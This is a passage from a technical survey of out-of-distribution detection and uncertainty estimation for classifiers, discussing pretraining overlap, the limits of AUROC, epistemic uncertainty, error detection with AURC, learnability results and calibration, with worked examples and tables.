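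Ray chose the final version because it had the highest average AUROC over the three OOD test sets, so CIFAR-100 influenced the choice of method even though it was not used in training. The effect is probably small with four variants, but it would be cleaner to choose the variant on some OOD datasets and report results on a different kind not used before. Anyone comparing the method with the deep ensemble should also state that the ensemble was trained without OOD examples.

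### What a pretrained model has already seen

A builder can find all the faults described so far in their own data, but pretraining is harder to check. Many classifiers now start from a network pretrained on a much larger collection, so removing cats from the last stage of training does not make cats new to the model. CLIP learns to match web images with their captions, and its training data may include nearly every common object. *What Remains OOD?* (2026) argues that such pretraining removes the fixed boundary between known and unknown classes on which OOD tests rely.

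A high score after pretraining doesn't prove that exposure to the test classes caused it. On NINCO, a vision transformer using Mahalanobis distance wrongly accepted 27.5% of OOD images with ImageNet-21K pretraining and 60.0% without it. Bitterwolf and colleagues checked which NINCO classes also occur in ImageNet-21K and found no clearly larger advantage on those classes. Pretraining may therefore have helped mostly by producing better features. Transformers pretrained with CLIP and then trained only on the usual ImageNet classes accepted more than 50% with the same method, so a larger pretraining dataset did not guarantee a better detector.

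The most direct way to measure the effect of exposure is to train a model without it. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (2024) did this for CLIP, though it studied classification accuracy rather than OOD detection. It trained one model on natural photographs only and another on an equally large sample that also contained renditions, such as drawings. The two models were about equally accurate on new natural photographs, but on most sets of renditions the photograph-only model was only about 40% as accurate as the other. Much of CLIP's apparent ability to generalise to drawings therefore came from seeing drawings during training.

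Few builders can retrain CLIP, so most look for overlap instead. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (2021) reports a search of CLIP's training data for copies of test images, which found none for 9 of 35 datasets. But a search for copies can't show that a category is new. A model that has never seen a particular photograph of a fur seal may still have seen thousands of other fur seals. *OODBench* (2026) estimates how much its OOD images overlap in meaning with the training data of open models, and concludes with 95% confidence that the overlap is at most 5% for at least 90% of such models. This kind of estimate depends on how one measures similarity, and nobody can repeat it directly for a model whose training data are secret.

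Another approach is to choose subjects that are rare on the web. The survey *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) recommends pathology slides and satellite images for this reason. *ICONIC-444* (2026) provides 3.1 million industrial images and tests three CLIP-based detectors on a task with almonds, where they generally did worse than specialised detectors. But CLIP was also worse at classifying the ID images, so its poor detection may partly reflect difficulty with almond images in general.

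A model can fail on a concept because it was missing from the training data or because the model learned it poorly, so failure does not prove that the concept is new to the model. *What Remains OOD?* tested 37 vision-language models and found that even the most recent group did badly on some concepts.

The evidence is even weaker for language models. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) used two families of language models, OPT and OLMo2. Its checks for whether the models had seen its OOD test sets in pretraining were mostly inconclusive, though they suggested that the models had not simply memorised the answers. One common check is to look for test questions to which the model assigns an unusually high probability. According to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), such signals can be weak for modern models, and small changes in wording can change the result.

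Release dates help more. *Information-Guided Identification of Training Data Imprint in (Proprietary) Large Language Models* (2025) treated GPQA, a set of newly written questions, as unlikely to be contaminated because it appeared after the models' training data ended. *None of the Others* (2025) points out that developers keep updating their models, so this reasoning applies only to the model versions in the study. A model can also learn about a test without seeing its questions. *DCR* (2025) gives the example of a dataset in which 70% of the answers are "neutral". A model that has read this may favour that answer.

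A paper that calls its test data "unseen" should therefore say what was unseen and how the builder knows.

| Claim | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The examples are new | They date from after the model's training data, or a search of those data finds no copies |
| The class is new to the final stage of training | The builder removed it before fine-tuning |
| The category, subject or style is new to the model | A search of all the training data by meaning, or a model trained without it |

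In the earlier example of a language model fine-tuned on science questions, even law questions written last week would cover a familiar subject, because the pretraining data almost certainly included law. CLIP's training data probably included house numbers too, so a detector built on CLIP may reject an image because it recognises a house number, which is not one of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. This is useful, but it gives little evidence about how the detector would handle a kind of object that was absent from CLIP's training data.

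## What a high detection score says about uncertainty

Suppose a dataset swap has none of the faults described so far: the OOD classes are new to the classifier, no familiar objects appear in the images, and no simple statistic separates the two sets. An AUROC close to 1 then shows that OOD images nearly always get higher OOD scores than in-distribution images. Papers often treat it as evidence for the broader claim that the classifier's uncertainty is high wherever its predictions are unreliable.

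### A perfect score from an overconfident model

A classifier that is 99% confident on every CIFAR-10 image and 98% confident on every house number has an AUROC of 1.0, because its confidence is always lower on house numbers. But all the labels it gives to house numbers are wrong, and a user who accepts any prediction with at least 90% confidence would accept all of them.

Suppose a model labels 99% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, with 99% confidence in each label. It also assigns CIFAR-10 labels to house numbers with 98% confidence, and these labels are always wrong. Rejecting every image below 99% confidence would catch all the house numbers and keep all the CIFAR-10 images, so the model is a perfect detector of house numbers even though the probabilities it gives them are badly wrong. If house numbers make up 10% of the images in use, its average confidence is 98.9% but its accuracy is only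 89.1%.

### Doubt about the label and doubt about the input

Li and colleagues argue that most detectors fail for a more fundamental reason than scale. A classifier's uncertainty is about which known label applies, whereas OOD detection is meant to determine whether the input comes from the training distribution. The probabilities for airplane, cat and truck must add up to 1, which leaves no probability for "none of these". If the network separates cats from vehicles by their fur, it will confidently classify a dog as a cat.

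A ResNet-18 trained on only the airplanes, cats and trucks in CIFAR-10 reached 95% accuracy, but its internal features for dogs overlapped almost entirely with those for cats. Detecting the dogs by Mahalanobis distance gave an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Confidence can fail in the same way. A small network trained on cars and trucks was about as confident on dogs as on trucks.

Training on three classes does little to make a network learn what distinguishes a dog, so these examples show only that the failure is possible. Li and colleagues therefore also tested four networks trained on ImageNet. As in Balachandran's check, they trained a linear classifier, which they call an oracle, on labelled features from both the ID and the OOD set. Even with these labels, the oracle could not fully separate ImageNet from ImageNet-OOD, the hand-checked set described earlier. They treat its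 remaining errors as unavoidable for any feature-based method, which is slightly too strong because a detector with a curved boundary could do better than a linear one.

Mahalanobis distance did worse than the oracle, mostly because it gave weight to irrelevant features. Its AUROC rose by more than 10 percentage points on average when the team kept only the directions in feature space that worked best for each OOD set. But the best directions for ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on iNaturalist's photographs of plants, so a builder who doesn't know what kind of OOD data to expect can't choose the right directions.

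Larger models reduced the problem but did not remove it. The team tested 12 models of increasing size, up to ViT-G/14, a vision transformer pretrained on internet-scale data. On ImageNet-OOD, the oracle still fell short by over 5% with that model, and the best of six detection methods always did worse than the oracle. At a threshold that accepts 95% of ID images, maximum softmax probability accepted 56% of the ImageNet-OOD images with ViT-G/14 and 83% with ResNet-18.

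Ambiguous ID images cause the opposite error. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, so a good classifier should be unsure which label to give. When Li and colleagues used just these photographs as the ID set, the AUROC against ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. More accurate confidence can't fix this. Suppose 20% of ID images are ambiguous between two labels and get 50% confidence, while the rest get 99%. If every OOD image gets 60%, the AUROC is 0.8. Raising the confidence on the ambiguous images above 60% would increase the AUROC but make the model's probabilities wrong.

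Their evidence from text is weaker. They tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using a similar dataset, SNLI, as OOD data. At the same kind of threshold, four scores accepted 95% to 96% of the SNLI examples. But SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data, so accepting its examples may be right, as with the product reviews shown to a film-review classifier.

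Training for detection can also make a classifier worse at its main task. Outlier exposure trains a network to be uncertain on a chosen set of OOD images. With a CIFAR-10 network, it improved detection of most new classes, but accuracy fell by more than 10% on altered or separately collected images of the original classes. A table of AUROCs alone would have shown only the improvement.

### Does epistemic uncertainty avoid the problem?

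Softmax confidence may be the wrong quantity to test. Epistemic uncertainty is supposed to grow as inputs get further from the training data, so a method that estimates it, such as a deep ensemble, might detect the dogs that softmax confidence misses.

Li and colleagues use a limiting case to argue that epistemic uncertainty cannot be the same as OOD uncertainty. As ID data accumulate, the range of model parameters that fit them shrinks towards a single setting, and epistemic uncertainty falls towards zero everywhere. Dogs would still be OOD for a classifier of airplanes, cats and trucks.

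To illustrate this, they trained a last layer on fixed ResNet-18 features to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks. They estimated the uncertainty in its weights with a Laplace approximation, which fits a normal distribution around the best weights. With more training data, out-of-distribution detection got worse and approached that of an ordinary single model. They apply the same argument to deep ensembles but didn't include one in this experiment.

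Whether in-distribution data can determine a model's predictions far from that data depends on how flexible the model is. A linear last layer has few weights, and enough in-distribution data can determine all of them, which also fixes its predictions far from the data. A more flexible model may fit the training region in many ways that give different predictions elsewhere, and more data from the same region wouldn't remove those differences.

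The choice of score matters too, because AUROC doesn't depend on the scale of the scores. Suppose y = wx plus noise with a standard deviation of 1, and we estimate w from n examples whose inputs have a mean square of 1. The estimated mean at x then has a standard error of |x|/√n.

| Training examples | Epistemic SD at x = 1 | Epistemic SD at x = 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 0.1 |

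The distant input always has ten times the epistemic uncertainty, so scoring by epistemic uncertainty alone would give the same ranking at both sample sizes. If the score is total uncertainty, small differences in noise between inputs could determine the ranking with 10,000 examples, because the epistemic variance at x = 10 is then 0.01, compared with a noise variance of 1. Li and colleagues plot maximum softmax probability, which mixes the two kinds of uncertainty, and this mixing may explain some of the decline they show.

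Neither point helps the ensemble in the dog example, because its epistemic uncertainty is high only where its networks disagree. If every network has learned that furry things are cats, they all label the dog a cat. Their agreement is reasonable, since the only available labels are airplane, cat and truck.

Ensembles do help on the usual benchmarks, though. Hofman, Damke and colleagues (2026) compared uncertainty methods on ImageNet using the benchmark in their software package, *probly*. Deep ensembles and several other methods clearly beat a single network on far OOD data (textures and iNaturalist).

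How much an ensemble helps depends on the formula used to measure its disagreement. In *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025) computed three versions of epistemic uncertainty from the same CIFAR-10 ensembles. Mutual information had an AUROC of 0.86 against CIFAR-100 and 0.87 against SVHN. A version based on whether the predicted labels differ had AUROCs of 0.76 and 0.78. If one network gives "cat" a probability of 99% and another gives it 51%, with "dog" as the only alternative, mutual information is 0.19, but the label-based version is zero because both networks predict "cat".

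Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier also discuss the criticism by Li and colleagues. They accept that AUROC reflects both the quality of an uncertainty measure and the kind of shift in the test, and warn against treating mutual information as the best measure everywhere. *Epistemic Learning from Imprecise Annotation* (2026) cites the same criticism in rejecting OOD detection as a test of its epistemic uncertainty, and reports AUROCs only as an additional result.

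### The best method changes with the pair

A test on only two pairs may also rank the wrong detector first. In *No True State-of-the-Art?*, Tajwar, Kumar and colleagues (2021) ran several detectors on 16 pairs built from three ID sets and seven OOD sets, all with the same network design. One detector, ODIN, is a variant of maximum softmax probability that rescales the network's outputs and slightly alters each image before scoring it. The table shows how many of the 16 pairs the first method in each row won.

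| Comparison | All training data | 10% of training data |
|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance against ODIN | 12 | 3 |
| Mahalanobis distance against maximum softmax probability | 14 | 7 |
| ODIN against maximum softmax probability | 14 | 13 |

No method won every comparison, even with all the training data. ODIN lost to Mahalanobis distance on 12 of the 16 pairs, but if an author picked three pairs at random, ODIN would win at least two of them about 14% of the time. An author who chose pairs after seeing the results could pick three that ODIN won. The counts don't show the size of each win, so some reversals may be too small to matter.

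The size of the training set also changes how the detection methods rank. Mahalanobis distance does worse with a tenth of the data, which Tajwar and colleagues attribute to the difficulty of estimating its covariance matrix. For 512 features, that matrix has 131,328 distinct entries.

They also built two artificial datasets that show why neither type of detector is always better. In one, the OOD points lie far from both the training data and the boundary between the two classes. A linear classifier becomes more confident with distance from the boundary. If its log-odds equal x, for instance, it is 95% confident at x = 3 and 99.995% confident at x = 10. Maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 0 on this dataset, while a detector based on distance to the nearest training point had an AUROC of 1.0. In the other dataset, the OOD points lie near the boundary and close to a few stray training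 points. Maximum softmax probability had an AUROC of 1.0 on this one, and the distance detector had 0.325.

This is compatible with the finding by Mukhoti and colleagues that models which do well on standard pairs also tend to do well on new sets. Better features can help on many pairs even when the best way to score those features varies from pair to pair.

### Detecting errors is a different task

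Users often want an uncertainty estimate so that they can reject predictions that are likely to be wrong. An OOD test instead measures how well the estimate separates OOD inputs from ID ones, as Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) point out in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*. Suppose a classifier that separates apes from bears is given images of a kind of ape that was missing from training. If we label these images OOD, high confidence on them lowers the classifier's score, even when its answer "ape" is correct. High confidence on ID images raises the score, even when the classifier gets them wrong.

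They recommend the area under the risk-coverage curve (AURC), which averages the error rate on accepted predictions over all thresholds. "Coverage" here means the share of predictions accepted, not the share of targets inside an interval. Suppose five predictions, from most to least confident, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. Accepting only the first, then the first two, and so on up to all five gives error rates of 0, 0, 1/3, 1/4 and 2/5, so the AURC is about 0.20. Moving the first wrong prediction down one place would lower the AURC to 0.13.

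The next table gives their AURCs for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100, where lower is better.

| Test data | Maximum softmax probability | Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test images | 0.014 | 0.021 |
| New subclasses of the trained classes | 0.070 | 0.158 |
| Corrupted images | 0.069 | 0.083 |
| With CIFAR-10 as new classes | 0.238 | 0.219 |
| With TinyImageNet as new classes | 0.255 | 0.222 |
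| With SVHN as new classes | 0.456 | 0.470 |

The values can be compared within a row but not between rows. Every image from a new class counts as an error, so with equal numbers of ID and OOD images, even a perfect ordering would have an AURC of about 0.15. Mahalanobis distance had the lower AURC on two of the three sets of new classes, while maximum softmax probability did better on all three kinds of image that the classifier could label correctly. Jaeger and colleagues found that simple softmax scores were best or close to best across all their datasets, except on new classes.

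Results on the two tasks differ because the tasks require different orderings. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier prove that the expected area under the error curve is lowest when we accept predictions in order of increasing expected loss. Consider an ordinary photograph with two equally plausible labels, and a drawing from a new source that the classifier would label correctly 95% of the time. To avoid errors, we should reject the photograph first, but to detect OOD inputs we should reject the drawing first, so no single ranking suits both tasks.

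Newer papers report similar results. In the ImageNet benchmark by Hofman, Damke and colleagues, ensembles clearly beat a single network at far OOD detection, but the single network was highly competitive at selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Measures for Ordinal Classification through Binary Reduction* (2025) studies classes with a natural order, such as ratings. Entropy-based measures did better than variance-based ones at OOD detection, but not at error detection.

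Jaeger and colleagues also checked whether epistemic measures have the expected advantage on new classes. For a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, they used Monte Carlo dropout to compute mutual information, the epistemic part, and expected entropy, the aleatoric part. With SVHN as the new classes, the AURC was 0.453 for mutual information and 0.429 for expected entropy. With TinyImageNet, it was 0.212 and 0.196. Expected entropy had the lower, and therefore better, AURC in both cases. Dropout only roughly estimates epistemic uncertainty, so a better approximation might reverse this result, but calling a measure epistemic or aleatoric does not guarantee that it detects that kind of uncertainty.

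### From a few pairs to unseen kinds of data

Testing on several OOD sets reduces the risk of an unlucky choice, but it is hard to say how many would be enough. SVHN's test images are all examples of one kind of unfamiliar data. If a detector passed on five kinds drawn at random from everything a system might encounter, the 95% upper confidence limit for the share of kinds on which it fails would still be 45%. Standard OOD sets are not a random sample, so even this limit doesn't apply to them.

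Learning theorists have studied whether any detector can be guaranteed to work on unknown kinds of OOD data. Fang and colleagues (2022) treated OOD detection as telling two distributions apart when only one is available in training, and showed that this can be impossible even under fairly strict assumptions. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) examined which additional assumptions make it possible.

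Even if ID and OOD data never overlap, a detector may not be able to learn to tell them apart. Suppose all training inputs lie between 0 and 1. The ID data might fill that interval, or they might consist of a very long list of separate points with OOD data in the gaps. No finite sample can rule out either possibility, and the right decision about a new point in a gap depends on which is true.

The table summarises their results. "Learnable" means that enough ID examples can bring a detector's error as close to zero as desired. The last column shows whether one sample size is enough for every case the assumptions allow.

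| Assumptions about ID and OOD data | Learnable? | One sample size for all cases? |
|---|---|---|
| No overlap | No | No |
| Separated by more than a known distance | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a bounded size |
| No overlap, and either distribution has a density with a known degree of smoothness | Yes | Yes, if the ID region has a bounded size |
| No overlap, and the ID region is convex (has no holes or dents) | No, in two or more dimensions | No |
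| No overlap, and the ID region is convex and has a density | Yes | No, even with a bounded size |

The second row has a simple detector. If OOD data are always more than a distance τ from ID data, we can accept every input within τ of a training example and reject the rest. This never accepts an OOD input, and it rejects fewer ID inputs as training examples fill the ID region.

It may need an impossible number of examples, though. With τ = 0.2, we can divide a unit square into 64 cells small enough that one training example in a cell makes the whole cell acceptable. A ten-dimensional unit cube needs about a trillion cells, and a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 dimensions.

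These are worst-case results, so they don't show that a particular detector will fail on a particular dataset. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical methods may work because real data and benchmarks have helpful properties, such as a clear separation in a network's feature space. SVHN may well be clearly separated in a CIFAR-10 classifier's feature space, but the dogs were not in that of the network trained on airplanes, cats and trucks. A builder can check the separation for any OOD set they have, but has to assume it for kinds of data that nobody has collected yet.

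An experiment by Li and colleagues shows that known OOD examples can have a narrow benefit. They trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with an extra "OOD" class of cups and skyscrapers. The extra class helped the network detect bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but not hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines. Reporting only the results for bottles and cans would have made the detector look much more general than it was.

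### What else to measure

A paper that makes a claim about uncertainty, and not just about detecting one kind of OOD image, needs tests in which the model's predictions can be right or wrong.

| Claim | Test data | Measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stays accurate under shift | Altered images of the trained classes, such as CIFAR-10-C | Calibration error at each level of alteration |
| Low confidence identifies mistakes | Ordinary and altered images of the trained classes | AUROC for wrong against correct predictions, with accuracy |
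| Rejecting uncertain predictions reduces errors | The mixture of inputs expected in use | AURC, and error rates at chosen shares accepted |

To compute calibration error, we sort predictions into bins by confidence, measure the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighted by bin size. If one bin holds 600 blurred photographs with 95% average confidence and 80% accuracy, and the other holds 400 with 60% average confidence and 55% accuracy, the error is 0.6 × 15 + 0.4 × 5 = 11 percentage points. For regression, the equivalent check is the coverage of the prediction intervals, which fell sharply on the label-range splits.

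The AUROC for error detection should be reported with accuracy because a method can change which errors the classifier makes. A method that adds 100 obvious mistakes may get a higher AUROC for catching them. Jaeger and colleagues found a milder version of this problem with ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate the probability of the correct class. On CIFAR-100, ConfidNet had a better AUROC than the averaged confidence from Monte Carlo dropout. But dropout made the classifier more accurate, and its AURC, where lower is better, was 0.067 compared with 0.073 for ConfidNet.

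A model can do well at selective prediction and still be poorly calibrated, so testing one can't replace testing the other. The classifier with 99% confidence on CIFAR-10 and 98% on house numbers is wrong on 10.9% of images when a tenth of them are house numbers. Rejecting the least confident tenth would remove all the house numbers and cut the error rate to 1%. The classifier therefore does very well at selective prediction on this mixture, even though it gives every house number a wrong label with 98% confidence.

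Comparisons with maximum softmax probability also need enough numerical precision. A very confident network can produce many probabilities that round to exactly 1, so the score can't rank those predictions. For a vision transformer on CIFAR-10, Jaeger and colleagues found that standard 32-bit numbers lowered the error-detection AUROC from 0.949 to 0.859. Without a check at 64-bit precision, rounding alone could make a new method appear to beat the softmax score by 9 points.
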